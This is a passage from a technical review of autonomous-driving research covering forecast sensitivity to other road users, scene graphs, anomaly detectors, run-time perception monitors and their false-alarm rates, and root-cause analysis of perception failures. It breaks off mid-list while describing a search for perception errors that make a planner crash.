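| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m |

For MultiPath++, the overall error rose by only 0.019 metres (5%), but the error in individual scenes moved up or down by an average of 0.141 metres (37.5% of the original error). These changes mostly cancelled out, because scenes that got worse added 0.080 metres to the average and scenes that got better removed 0.061. Most scenes changed by less than 0.1 metres, but a few changed by more than 1 metre and some by as much as 8. In one scene, the model stopped predicting a right turn that the car then made.

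The models distinguished to some extent between causal and non-causal agents. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of each, the change averaged 0.145 metres for causal agents and 0.051 metres for non-causal ones. They suggest that the remaining sensitivity arises partly because deleting most of the agents leaves a scene emptier than almost any in the training data. Some models also seem to use parked cars instead of the map they receive to infer where the road is, since a few forecasts no longer followed the road layout once the cars were deleted.

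Some of the measured sensitivity may be legitimate. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) objects that people labelled the agents one at a time but the test deletes them in groups. If two pedestrians block a lane, for example, it clears only when both are removed. The labelling instructions also only required labellers to mark the car directly ahead in a queue of five, although the first car's brake lights help predict what the fifth will do.

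### Neighbours that help and neighbours that mislead

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to estimate each neighbour's effect on the forecast error separately. The method adds the neighbours to the scene in different orders and averages the change in error from adding each one. Suppose a forecast is off by 2.0 metres with no neighbours, 1.2 with only a cyclist, 2.1 with only a parked van and 1.5 with both. The cyclist lowers the error by 0.8 metres when added first and 0.6 when added second, an average of 0.7. The van raises it by 0.1 metres when added first and 0.3 when added second, an average of 0.2.

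The researchers then compared forecasts made with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones, and with none. Errors are in metres.

| Model and data | All neighbours | Helpful only | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop, interacting pairs, Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

On nuScenes, misleading neighbours cancelled more than half of the benefit that the helpful ones could have brought. On the much larger Waymo dataset, they had almost no effect on the error of MTR and EDA, and removing every neighbour raised MTR's error by 28%. Misleading neighbours again had a noticeable effect on BeTop, which forecasts two interacting agents together. The "helpful only" column is somewhat optimistic in every row, because the researchers chose those neighbours after seeing the true path.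 This selection would lower the error a little even if each neighbour's effect were random.

Jost and colleagues also trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting values. Each copy was consistent from run to run, but which neighbours helped differed between the copies nearly as much as it would by chance. If the relations between road users had determined what the model learned, these differences should have been smaller. A developer who retrains such a model may therefore get a similar average score but errors in different scenes.

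Deleting the agents labelled causal in the 2022 study changed MTR's error by 61.7%, while deleting the far more numerous non-causal agents changed it by 12.7%, so the model responds mainly to the neighbours that people consider relevant. But a causal agent was only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast. A filter that limits how much information passes from neighbours reduced the change from deleting non-causal agents to 11.6%, but did not make the model any better at distinguishing them from causal ones.

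### How a low average error hides a failed merge

Suppose 2% of scenes involve yielding or merging, and a model's error is 5 metres in those scenes and 0.5 metres in the rest. The average error is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.59 metres. Halving the error in the yielding and merging scenes lowers the average to 0.54 metres. Reducing the error in the other scenes by 6 centimetres lowers it to 0.53 metres, so a developer who is guided by the average will prefer the second change, although it does not reduce the error in yielding or merging scenes.

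Scoring only the most accurate of several forecasts hides more errors. If five of six predicted paths show a van staying in its lane and the sixth shows it cutting in, the measured error is close to zero when the van cuts in. Yet the model may have given the sixth path a probability of 1%, which a planner could reasonably have ignored.

Forecasting each agent separately also misses how the agents' choices depend on each other. For example, two cars approach a gap wide enough for one, and each is equally likely to go or wait. A separate forecast of 50% for each car is correct, but a planner that multiplies the forecasts calculates that both cars will go 25% of the time and both will wait 25% of the time. In reality, one nearly always gives way to the other. A per-agent error measure doesn't test for this dependence.

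### Specifying who influences whom

Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober (2025), in *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions*, compared several ways of supplying that relation to one forecasting model. The model builds a graph with arrows from each influencing agent to the agent it influences, then forecasts them in that order. For two cars A and B, where A goes first, it calculates:

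P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

In one version, the network learned the arrows only from their effect on its forecasts. In others, the researchers trained it to reproduce arrows that followed a rule. Under the simplest rule, if the recorded future paths of two agents cross, the agent that reaches the crossing point first counts as influencing the other.

That rule misses a pedestrian who waits at the kerb for a stream of cars, because the paths never cross while the pedestrian is waiting. A second rule therefore speeds up unusually slow agents and checks whether their paths would have crossed those of other agents if neither had reacted to the other. This can capture yielding, an interaction in which nothing visibly happens. The recorded future is available only in training, so on the road the model has to predict the arrows from past motion.

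Across four datasets of real traffic, Mészáros and colleagues found that letting the network infer the relations between road users harmed performance more often than not. Well-defined relations, such as which road user passes first, often clearly improved it. Because the rest of the model stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that explicit relations help. However, the evidence covers only one kind of model, and a person had to decide in advance what counts as an interaction.

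### GraphPilot: scene graphs as training material

*GraphPilot* tests relations in driving models, which take camera images, sometimes lidar, and a spoken-style instruction such as "turn left at the intersection", and output a path. The researchers added a scene graph, written as text, to the instruction during training.

The full graph places each road user in a lane, each lane in a road and each road in a junction. It also records which lanes connect and which traffic light controls which lane. It describes relations between road users by direction ("in direct front of", "left of") and by degree of closeness, including one for a near collision. A shorter version keeps only the road users and the relations between them. A typical entry records a bicycle as directly in front of the ego vehicle, to its right and visible.

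Software can calculate nearly all of these facts from positions and headings. The graph has no entry for "towed by", "getting off" or "giving way to", so it would not distinguish the hitched trailer from the unhitched one in the many-to-one argument. The experiment can show whether stating geometric relations in words helps a model use them.

#### Driving scores

The main comparison is between models given further training with and without graphs. Neither kind received a graph during testing. The driving score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. The researchers tried six combinations of text format and prompt wording.

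| Driving model | Without graphs | With graphs, average of six | With graphs, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 41.5 | 47.4 | 45.5–51.8 |
| BEVDriver | 48.9 | 49.5 | 42.2–56.1 |
| SimLingo | 87.4 | 88.3 | 87.9–88.9 |

*GraphPilot* emphasises each model's best result, which for BEVDriver is a gain of 7.2 points. BEVDriver's average gain is only 0.6 points, and three of the six combinations scored below the version trained without graphs. A relation means the same in any text format, so this spread suggests that wording affected the result as much as the relations did.

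To isolate the effect of the relations, the researchers took the combination that had scored 51.8 and trained LMDrive with parts of the graph missing. Adding the prompt with an empty graph raised the score from 41.5 to 44.1. Listing the road users without relations raised it to 46.0, and restoring the relations brought it to 51.8. Relations account for 5.8 points of the 10.3-point gain. However, each score is an average of three runs, and the version without relations had a standard deviation of 4.3 points between runs, so the true contribution could be much smaller.

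The relations helped LMDrive complete more of its routes, while the infraction factor stayed at 0.86. In a wider breakdown, the models trained with graphs ran red lights about twenty times as often as the one trained without them (2.07 against 0.10 on the benchmark's measure). They also met more lights because they completed 56% of the route instead of 48%, but that can hardly explain a twentyfold difference. The short graphs used here leave out traffic lights, yet the full graph, which includes them, gave a lower driving score of 43.6.

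All these tests ran in a simulator, which supplied perfect positions for the graphs. On recorded nuScenes drives, the paths planned by a fourth model trained with graphs left the drivable area less often (1.19 against 1.45) but collided slightly more often (0.227 against 0.195).

#### Relations in models that never saw a graph

The researchers then probed LMDrive to find out what it had learned. A probe is a small classifier that receives only the numbers inside a trained model and predicts a fact from them, in this case whether each of 11 relations holds. Guessing would score 50%.

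The probes scored about 77% on the model trained without graphs and 78% to 80% on those trained with them. Most of the relational information was therefore already present without graph training, as expected on the "implicit" view. The exception was near collisions, which one probe recovered only 54.9% of the time from the model trained without graphs, barely better than guessing, and 61.9% to 80.1% of the time from those trained with them. Of the relations listed, near collisions bear most directly on safety, and they are presumably rare in the training data.

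A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. The probe scored 80.1% with graphs written in JSON, a structured data format, and 61.9% with plain text, but LMDrive drove worse after training on JSON.

#### Corrupted graphs

In a further test, LMDrive also received graphs while driving, and the researchers damaged some of them by deleting 20% to 60% of the entries and links and changing 10% to 30% of the labels. An LMDrive model trained without graphs scored 44.7 with intact graphs and 41.4 with the most damaged ones. A model trained with graphs scored 46.9 and 47.3 under the same conditions.

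*GraphPilot* interprets this as robustness, but it might equally mean that the trained model made little use of the graph. A planner that depended on the statement "the bicycle is directly in front" should drive worse when that statement is missing or wrong. The scores without graphs support the second explanation, because LMDrive did slightly better when trained with graphs and tested without them than when it had them in both training and testing.

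### Building graphs from real detections

In a real car, software has to build the graph from its own detections. In the question-answering system built by Tian and colleagues, the accuracy of the answers depended heavily on this step. Their best single detector found 77% of the real objects, and pooling three detectors raised this to 88%. But answers based on the raw pool were only 28.10% accurate, compared with 65.04% for the finished system, because the pool contained many duplicates and contradictions.

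Their remedy chooses a consistent set of objects. The software assigns each possible set an "energy" and looks for a set with low energy. Strong evidence for an object lowers the energy, while a likely duplicate, an implausible motion or a lack of support from neighbouring frames raises it. For example, two boxes may show the same car. Keeping the first contributes −2, keeping the second contributes −1.5, and keeping both adds a duplicate penalty of 3. The total is −2 for the first box alone and −0.5 for both, so the software drops the second. If the boxes showed two people standing close together, the same calculation could delete one, as non-maximum suppression does.

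A correct graph doesn't guarantee correct reasoning either. Given the true objects, the system answered 85% of simple counting questions correctly, but only 54% of those involving a relation between objects. It took 1.26 seconds per question on a workstation and 57 seconds on a small computer of the kind that might fit in a vehicle. Tian and colleagues intend it for offline analysis.

Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, use graphs to search recorded drives for events such as a car cutting in. They describe a cut-in as a sequence in which one vehicle drives in the lane to the right, then partly enters the ego vehicle's lane, then is directly ahead within a set distance. The software checks this sequence against a graph for each video frame. The table shows its agreement with a separate set of rules,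 as an F1 score where 1 is perfect.

| Information in the graph | Cutting in | Following within 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and tracking | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Plus labelled positions and speeds | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Plus a detailed map | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The large improvement comes from labels supplied with the dataset, which a car on the road wouldn't have. The rules used for comparison also rely on those labels and maps, so part of the agreement comes from using the same inputs.

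Many of the remaining errors came from detection and tracking. The software split 34% of the real tracks into two or more pieces, and the longest piece covered on average 64% of the time the road user was in view. If the software numbers a car 12 in the next lane and 31 once it has moved across, no single tracked vehicle completes the sequence, so the software misses the cut-in even though the graph looks normal in every frame. When Ramdhan and colleagues ignored which vehicle the software had picked out, the score for following rose from 0.61 to 0.80, so the software had often found the event but attached it to the wrong car.

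The software also had difficulty with school buses. It found only 57% of the intervals in which one was present, mainly because the detector missed partly hidden buses. A language model then checked whether the stop sign on the side of the bus was extended. It detected the extended sign at least once in all seven real cases, but it also reported one in seven other recordings, sometimes because it mistook a visible but retracted sign for an extended one.

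### Explicit relations or more data

The main evidence for explicit relations is the comparison by Mészáros and colleagues, in which the network usually did worse when it had to find the relations itself. Two other results support this. Five copies of QEANet learned different dependencies from identical data, and the result for near collisions in LMDrive was close to chance. All three suggest that training on paths alone leaves some relations poorly learned.

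Other results favour learning from data. Roelofs and colleagues trained models on 10% to 100% of the Waymo training set, and both error and sensitivity to irrelevant agents fell as the data grew. Randomly dropping stationary agents during training also cut one model's average change per scene from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. The basketball result suggests that models learn interactions when the data contain enough of them. But none of these experiments used nearly as much driving data as a commercial fleet records, so they can't rule out that a company's model captures relations that a research model misses.

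The two views also conflict less than they seem to. Relations can be used to train a model that doesn't have to output them while driving, as in GraphPilot. This avoids building a graph from faulty detections, but leaves engineers no graph to inspect after a mistake. Driving software can also misuse an explicit link, as happened with the articulated bus, or the link can be false, as when Waymo's software treated a waiting car as impeding a school bus.

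A more decisive experiment would train the same model on increasing amounts of data, with and without labelled relations, and score it only on scenes where someone yields, merges or gets off a bus. If any advantage from the labels disappeared as the data grew, they would mainly be a way to train with less data. If it persisted, there would be good reason to keep such relations explicit.

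## Anomaly detectors and run-time monitors

A car on the road can't check its perception against the correct answers, as the researchers did in the experiments above, so it needs another way to tell that something is wrong. Two different tasks are called anomaly detection. A road anomaly detector looks for abnormal events in traffic, such as a car spinning across two lanes. A run-time monitor looks for errors in the vehicle's own perception while it drives, such as a pedestrian missing from the object list.

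A road anomaly and a perception failure can each occur without the other. The software might track the spinning car perfectly, yet miss a child at an ordinary bus stop. A road anomaly detector can work correctly and still raise no alert when the software misses the child, because the road is normal.

### Kinds of anomaly

The word "anomaly" has no agreed definition. Jiao, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on video anomaly detection in dynamic scenes with moving cameras*, point out that cars are normal on a road but abnormal in a pedestrian zone. A camera on a car adds a complication, because the car may be involved in the accident that the camera is filming.

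Researchers often order anomalies by how difficult they are to detect, as Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) note in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*. A rough version of that order is:

| Kind of anomaly | Example | What software needs in order to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pixels | A dead row in a camera image | A single image |
| Unknown object | A mattress on a motorway | A model of familiar objects |
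| Odd combination | A pickup facing backwards behind a tow truck | A model of how familiar objects usually fit together |
| Abnormal behaviour | A car swerving from lane to lane | Motion over several moments |

The order of difficulty has exceptions, such as thin fog, which affects only pixels but can be harder to detect than a swerving car. Relational context matters most for odd combinations of objects and abnormal behaviour, where each object may be familiar on its own.

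### An ensemble of three experts

*An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes Xen, a road anomaly detector that uses video from one forward-facing camera. An anomaly can involve the ego vehicle, two other road users, or one other road user alone, and Xen has a separate module, or "expert", for each case. The experts learn only from normal driving, so a high score means something differs from the training data. Developers therefore don't need to collect thousands of crash videos, but harmless rare events can also score highly.

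- **Scene expert.** One part predicts the next video frame from the previous four and scores the difference from the actual frame. This works if the ego vehicle spins, but not if it slides slowly into the car ahead, because each frame then follows predictably from the last. Another part therefore compresses and reconstructs a map of depth and motion. It reconstructs unfamiliar scenes poorly, such as one in which another car's bumper fills the view.
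- **Interaction expert.** This module takes the boxes of two road users over three frames (0.3 seconds), compresses their joint movement into four numbers, and tries to reconstruct both paths. Two cars closing in on each other without braking should produce a large error. To limit computation, the expert considers at most the 20 closest pairs.
- **Behaviour expert.** This module forecasts each road user's box for the next ten frames, so up to ten earlier forecasts exist for any moment. They agree if a car drives steadily and spread out if it starts to swerve. The spread, adjusted for the object's apparent size, is the score.

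#### How the Kalman filter combines the scores

The experts' scores have different scales, so Xen first converts each score s to (s − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in normal driving. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings, then smooths the results. The scene expert produces two readings and the others one each. The final score is roughly the average of the four smoothed values.

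With the paper's noise settings, the filter soon settles into moving each estimate about 27% of the way towards each new reading. Suppose all four readings are 0, then the interaction reading jumps to 4 and stays there. Its estimate rises to 1.1 after one frame, 1.9 after two and 3.2 after five (half a second), so a one-frame glitch has little effect. But because the other three readings are 0, the final score is only about 0.8 after half a second, which means an anomaly that only one expert detects has to be extreme to stand out.

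#### What Xen detects and misses

Ji and colleagues used DoTA, a collection of dashcam clips that each contain one anomaly. They trained Xen on the normal opening frames of 3,275 clips and tested it on 1,490 others. The table shows AUC, the percentage probability that a random anomalous frame scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50, and a perfect detector would reach 100.

| Experts used | All anomalies | Ego vehicle involved | Only others involved |
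|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 69.1 | 74.4 | 62.0 |
| Scene and interaction | 72.5 | 76.0 | 67.7 |
| Scene, interaction and behaviour | 74.4 | 77.3 | 70.6 |

As its design would suggest, the interaction expert added more for anomalies among other road users (5.7 points) than for those involving the ego vehicle (1.6). The behaviour expert's largest gain, also 5.7 points, was for other vehicles that lost control.

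The full system did best when the ego vehicle hit a vehicle ahead (80.2) and worst when another vehicle hit an obstacle (60.2). In the obstacle clips, the obstacle was often hidden, and the tracker often lost the vehicle after the impact. Sideways collisions between other vehicles were also difficult (66.8), because the vehicles tend to drift together slowly. Xen raised false alarms when the ego vehicle changed lanes sharply or drove fast through busy streets, because the next frame is also hard to predict in those situations.

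Xen also inherits the errors of the detector and tracker that supply its boxes. If the detector misses a child, the interaction expert has no pair that includes the child. If it has no valid pairs, its score is 0. A missed road user can therefore make a scene look less anomalous.

### Searching recordings for rare scenes

Le and colleagues looked for rare situations in 100 hours of driving on European roads. They cut the recordings into overlapping six-second windows and described each window with a few features, including change in speed, rain, glare, image blur, road surface, lane keeping and risk of collision.

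Their method builds on the isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random until each window stands alone. Unusual windows tend to need fewer splits. If a window needs h splits on average, its score is:

s = 2^(−h/c)

Here c is a typical number of splits, about 10.2 for the samples of 256 windows that Le and colleagues used. A window isolated after 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one isolated after five scores 0.71. Their version, Deep Isolation Forest, first mixes the features by passing them through neural networks with random weights. A single split can then isolate an unusual combination, such as high speed on snow, even if high speed and snow are each common.

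Le and colleagues had no human labels to test against, so they wrote rules that marked 550 windows as anomalous. Of the 100 windows that Deep Isolation Forest scored highest, 84 matched the rules, compared with 65 for an ordinary isolation forest. The paper later describes this as detecting 84% of the rule-based anomalies, but those 84 windows are only 15% of the 550. The rules also use the same features as the detector, so a match doesn't show that the scene was dangerous. Of 100 randomly chosen windows, 12 also matched, although the rules supposedly covered about 2% of the data.

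One rule flags severe rain on a dry road. A shower may have just begun, or the software may have misjudged the rain or the road. Engineers can check the video offline to find out which happened. A search for rare scenes can therefore also turn up perception errors.

In another scene that scored highly, a vehicle changed lanes abruptly without signalling and forced the recording car to brake. The features cover speed and collision risk but not turn signals, so the method probably detected the braking rather than the missing signal.

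### Do the results point to missing relations?

Xen's interaction expert provides the most direct evidence that modelling relations between road users helps to detect road anomalies. But it was also the first module in the comparison to track individual road users, and the behaviour expert, which doesn't model pairs of road users, then raised the score further. Ji and colleagues don't report a version with only the scene and behaviour experts, so part of the interaction expert's gain may come from tracking road users rather than from modelling their relations.

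Orlova, Kerssies and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying Traffic Anomaly Detection with Video Foundation Models*, trained a general video network with no module for objects or relations. It reached an AUC of 88.4 on DoTA, compared with 86.2 for the best earlier method, which models road users as a graph. These scores are not comparable with Xen's 74.4, because both methods, unlike Xen, learned from labelled anomalies. The network may have learned relations from the video, or it may rely on other cues, such as the jolt of the camera in a crash. Orlova and colleagues leave open whether adding explicit modules would improve the network.

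*VADER* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses relations between objects to describe anomalies in general video, including surveillance footage. It picks out key frames, computes a set of numbers for each pair of objects, and looks for moments when these numbers change sharply. It then gives a compressed version of the changes to a language model, which writes the description. Removing the relation module lowered an AI judge's score for reasonableness only from 0.428 to 0.419, and raised its score for detail from 0.442 to 0.477. Supplying relations as text from a ready-made scene graph gave a reasonableness score of 0.391, lower than with no relation module. Cheng and colleagues suggest that generic labels miss the specific interactions that matter in anomalies.

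In one failure, VADER reported a collision between cars but missed that one of them had run a red light. The relation that explained the crash was between a car and a traffic signal. VADER detects sharp changes between objects and tends to give more weight to strong motion, so it can miss a less conspicuous cause like this.

These studies test whether software can recognise or describe unusual events, not whether missing relational context causes an automated vehicle's perception to fail. A collision between two cars is an unusual interaction whether or not the ego vehicle's software represented it correctly. Even Xen's scores are a weak guide to the kind of event. When Ji and colleagues used them to decide whether an anomaly involved the ego vehicle, the result was correct for 67.3% of clips where it did and 57.7% of those where it did not.

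### Checks on the system itself

Run-time monitors check for signs that the vehicle's output is wrong. The simplest check uses the detector's confidence score and raises an alarm if, say, a pedestrian's score drops from 0.9 to 0.35. But a detector can give a wrong result a high score, and an object it misses completely may have no score to check.

A monitor can also compare sensors, for instance by checking cameras against radar. A mismatch suggests that at least one sensor is wrong, but the monitor still has to determine which.

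Run-time monitors can compare detections over time to find objects that appear or vanish without a reason. A pedestrian who was in the middle of an open road 0.1 seconds ago can't have left it, so if the detector now reports nothing there, that suggests a missed detection. This check works poorly if the detector never finds the pedestrian, or loses them for so long that the monitor stops flagging the absence.

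Physical plausibility checks test whether the perception software's output is physically possible. If a car's bounding box jumps 6 metres sideways in 0.1 seconds, its implied speed is 60 m/s (134 mph), so the software has probably confused two cars or misjudged a distance. But an empty road is physically plausible, so these checks cannot reveal a child who is missing from the output.

### A worked diagnosis

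Hu, in *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 paper from General Motors, combines several such checks for a camera-based detector. Its main check compares the detector's boxes with reference boxes from another source, such as another sensor, another vehicle or a shared model of the surroundings. For each reference object, the monitor multiplies the overlap (IoU) of the best-matching box by a class match between 0 and 1. A detected car matched to a reference truck gets 0.9, for example, because the mistake is minor. The false negative rate for a frame with J reference objects is:

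FN = (1/J) Σ (1 − overlap × class match)

Suppose the references contain a truck and a child, and the detector outputs one box, labelled "car", which overlaps the truck with an IoU of 0.8. The truck contributes 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 and the missing child contributes 1, so the false negative rate is FN = (0.28 + 1)/2 = 0.64. The false positive rate, which averages over the detector's boxes, is 0.28. The gap between the two rates suggests that the detector missed an object rather than reporting one that wasn't there.

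The monitor then looks for a cause:

- If the image is identical to the previous one, the data have probably frozen.
- If every pixel has the same value, the data are missing.
- If a frame takes unusually long to process, the software has a timing fault.

If all three checks are normal in this example, the most likely remaining explanation is what Hu calls a corner case, a scene that the trained network handles wrongly. The monitor reports its result for each type of fault as green, yellow or red.

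### Why shared errors raise no alarm

The diagnosis depends on the child being in the references. If the references come from a second camera facing the same low sun, the child may be missing from them too. The truck is then the only reference object, FN falls from 0.64 to 0.28, and the monitor may show green. Hu's method assumes the references are correct, and the paper acknowledges that a wrong reference can produce a wrong diagnosis.

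Any monitor that compares perception outputs can detect only disagreement between them, so it misses errors they share. If two modules both miss a child, they agree as closely as if both had correctly reported an empty road. If the reference source misses the child in 40% of the cases where the detector does, the comparison can't reveal those cases at any alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold only adds false alarms over small differences in bounding-box position.

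Agreement between successive steps is even weaker evidence, because they can all inherit the same mistake. If the tracker, forecast and planner all work from the same object list, they will all treat the road as empty when the detector misses the child. Tesla's camera degradation monitor carries a similar risk, since it assesses the view using the same images as the detector.

### Monitoring a detector's internal signals

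A monitor can work without references by learning which patterns inside a detector tend to accompany the detector's mistakes. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) did this for a lidar detector on nuScenes. Its monitor summarises the detector's internal activity in each frame and looks for warning patterns over four frames, or 1.5 seconds. In training, a frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

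The monitor's AUC was 70.4, compared with 68.6 for a version that used only one frame. A monitor that used the highest confidence score in each frame had an AUC of 43.6, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which makes a high score somewhere in the frame more likely.

When Yatbaz and colleagues set the four-frame monitor to flag 95% of the frames with errors, it also flagged 75.9% of the frames without errors. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained an error, so this setting gives about 872 true alarms and 3,870 false ones. About 18% of the flagged frames contain an error, barely more than the 15% of all frames that do. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as a supplement to other evidence rather than a standalone alarm.

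A detector's internal signals can look normal even when it fails. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares them with the output of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. This adds evidence from outside the detector, but if the detector misses a child in a dark image, the foundation model might miss the child too.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a far better monitor will raise mostly false alarms when dangerous errors are rare enough. Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains a dangerous error, and a monitor flags 95% of those frames and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. Per 100,000 frames, it raises an average of 0.95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is true. At ten frames a second, it raises a false alarm about every ten seconds.

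In general, if a share π of frames contains an error, the monitor flags a share r of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of normal frames, the probability that an alarm is true is:

rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

For half the alarms to be true at this error rate, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. Raising r from 95% to 100% would make almost no difference. With the 75.9% false alarm rate from *TRIM* and the same error rate, about one alarm in 80,000 would be true.

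Anomalies are so common in benchmarks that a method can do well on them and still raise far too many false alarms in ordinary traffic. In DoTA, for example, every clip contains an anomaly. False alarms matter less offline, where engineers can review the 100 strangest windows from 100 hours of driving and discard the harmless ones.

### Pooling alarms over time

A car can ease the base-rate problem by waiting for several flagged frames before it acts. Suppose each dangerous error lasts five frames, so that at the same overall rate one begins every 500,000 frames, and the monitor raises an alarm only after flagging three frames in a row. If its mistakes are independent from frame to frame, it still detects about 94% of the errors, while three false flags in a row occur only about once in a million frames. About two alarms in three are then true, but each takes another 0.2 seconds to raise.

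Assuming that false flags are independent across frames underestimates false alarms, because a confusing shadow or reflection usually stays in view. Suppose the monitor still wrongly flags 1% of normal frames, but each false flag has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame. The same rule then produces about 625 false alarms for every dangerous error. The results in *TRIM* also suggest caution about relying on multiple frames, since using four frames instead of one lowered the false alarm rate at 95% detection only from 81.8% to 75.9%. However, that monitor pools internal signals rather than finished alarms.

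### Ignoring errors that don't affect the plan

Many perception errors, like many hidden agents, do not change the ego vehicle's plan, so a monitor could ignore them. If a filter removed 99% of the false alarms in the base-rate example and kept all the true ones, about 10 false alarms would remain per 100,000 frames, and one alarm in 11 or 12 would be true. Combining this filter with pooling could further raise the share of true alarms.

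*TRIM* uses the strip in front of the car as a crude filter of this kind. A planner could filter more precisely by comparing its plans with and without the suspected object, as Chahe and colleagues did to rank hidden agents. This requires a monitor that indicates what might be missing and where, but *TRIM* flags only the frame as a whole.

A related approach changes what the car does instead of only raising an alarm. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested it in 54 simulated driving scenarios, all of which ended safely when the car received perfect information. With ordinary perception, 45 ended in a collision with the vehicle in front or a departure from the lane. A run-time correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the other nine scenarios stayed safe. The correction uses a model, built from data, of the true situations that could produce each perception output. In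 the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true situation was outside the model's range.

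## Root-cause studies across many failures

A run-time alarm can show that perception has gone wrong without showing which part of the software to repair. If a cyclist is missing from the final object list, the detector may have missed the cyclist, or a later module may have deleted a correct detection. Researchers look for recurring causes by either producing many failures in software they control or classifying the failures that companies report from the road.

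### Fault injection and intervention

In fault injection, engineers corrupt one module's output and record what the rest of the system does. They might delete a pedestrian from the detector's list, add a car that isn't there, or move a lorry's bounding box by 2 metres. Because they know which fault they caused, they can check whether a diagnosis is right.

In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (NDSS security symposium, 2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues used injected faults to test a diagnostic method called IRCA on Autoware, an open-source ADS, in the CARLA simulator. Autoware's most complete perception pipeline has ten modules. Two lidar detectors and a camera detector find objects, and the other modules merge, filter and track them.

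IRCA starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each module to every module that uses its output. The researchers took the graph from the system's design instead of inferring it from data. For each module, IRCA records whether the output omits an object, includes a ghost object, or contains a wrong class or measurement. These records don't identify the cause, because a module may just be passing on a mistake from an earlier one. If the detector misses a cyclist, the tracker's output will lack the cyclist too.

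IRCA therefore replaces a suspect module's output with the correct one from the simulator and replays the scenario. Suppose a detector feeds a size filter, which feeds a tracker, and the cyclist is missing from the tracker's output. If the cyclist appears once IRCA corrects the detector's output, the detector was at fault and the later modules work. If the cyclist is still missing, a later module is deleting a correct detection. The detector may be faulty as well, so IRCA also checks for errors partway along the chain. To save time, it tests half of a chain at once, and where branches merge, it starts with the shortest branch.

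The researchers injected one fault in six groups of scenarios and two faults in another six. They also recreated seven groups of real faults from Autoware's public bug reports. The table shows each method's average F1 score, in percent, for identifying the faulty modules.

| Faults | IRCA | AID | DVCA | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 95.4 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 47.2 |
| One injected | 96.7 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 87.1 |
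| Two injected | 88.6 | 63.6 | 57.3 | 59.6 |

AID comes from software debugging and assumes a single root cause. DVCA, designed to explain driving violations, stops searching after finding one cause. A method that correctly finds one of two faults and then stops has 100% precision and 50% recall, for an F1 score of 67%, so AID's and DVCA's low scores with two faults are unsurprising. RCD, from cloud computing, relies more on statistical patterns, although the researchers gave it the same graph as IRCA.

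IRCA's 95.4% is generous because a failure can have several causal paths, and the score compares IRCA's output only with the path that fits it best. When the researchers counted the modules on every path, IRCA's score for the full camera and lidar pipeline fell from 97.5% to 78.3%. The higher figure is relevant to a developer who needs only one working repair, but anyone trying to find every weakness should look at the lower one.

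### A cyclist beside a car

One of the real faults made Autoware miss a cyclist close to a car. The first lidar detector, a neural network, failed to recognise the cyclist because the cyclist's lidar points overlapped with the car's. The second, which groups neighbouring points into objects, merged the cyclist and the car into one obstacle. Correcting either detector could allow Autoware to detect the cyclist. Both detectors used the same lidar points and failed for the same reason, so neither served as a backup for the other in this case. Non-maximum suppression can similarly leave only one detection for two people standing close together.

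Wang and colleagues found a similar failure on a real test car, where the object list omitted a pedestrian standing 13 metres ahead beside a stationary car. Replacing the output of the point-grouping module made the pedestrian appear.

In another case, the car stopped at the foot of a ramp. The planner was receiving unfiltered lidar points in addition to the output of the object recognition modules, and it treated the ramp's surface as an obstacle. The recognition modules were working, but an engineer who saw only the stopped car might have spent weeks retraining them.

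IRCA needs a failure that engineers can reproduce and a correct output for each module it tests. A simulator provides both, but on the road someone has to reconstruct what was there. The method also needs separate modules with outputs that engineers can read and replace, which an action-only end-to-end model doesn't have. As tested, it stops at tracking, so it could trace why a system missed a child, but not why it wrongly predicted what the child would do. All seven groups of real faults involved missing objects, probably in part because developers prioritize those bugs.

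### Perception errors that make a planner crash

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the perception errors that do a given planner the most harm. They looked for sequences of errors that caused a crash while the detector's score stayed as high as possible. The search has three steps:

1. Hide one vehicle from the planner for the whole drive. If the ego vehicle then crashes, keep that vehicle as a candidate.
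2. Shorten the time for which it is hidden until the gap is only just long enough to cause the crash.
3. At random, replace missed detections with detections that are slightly out of position. Keep each change that raises the score and still leads to a crash.

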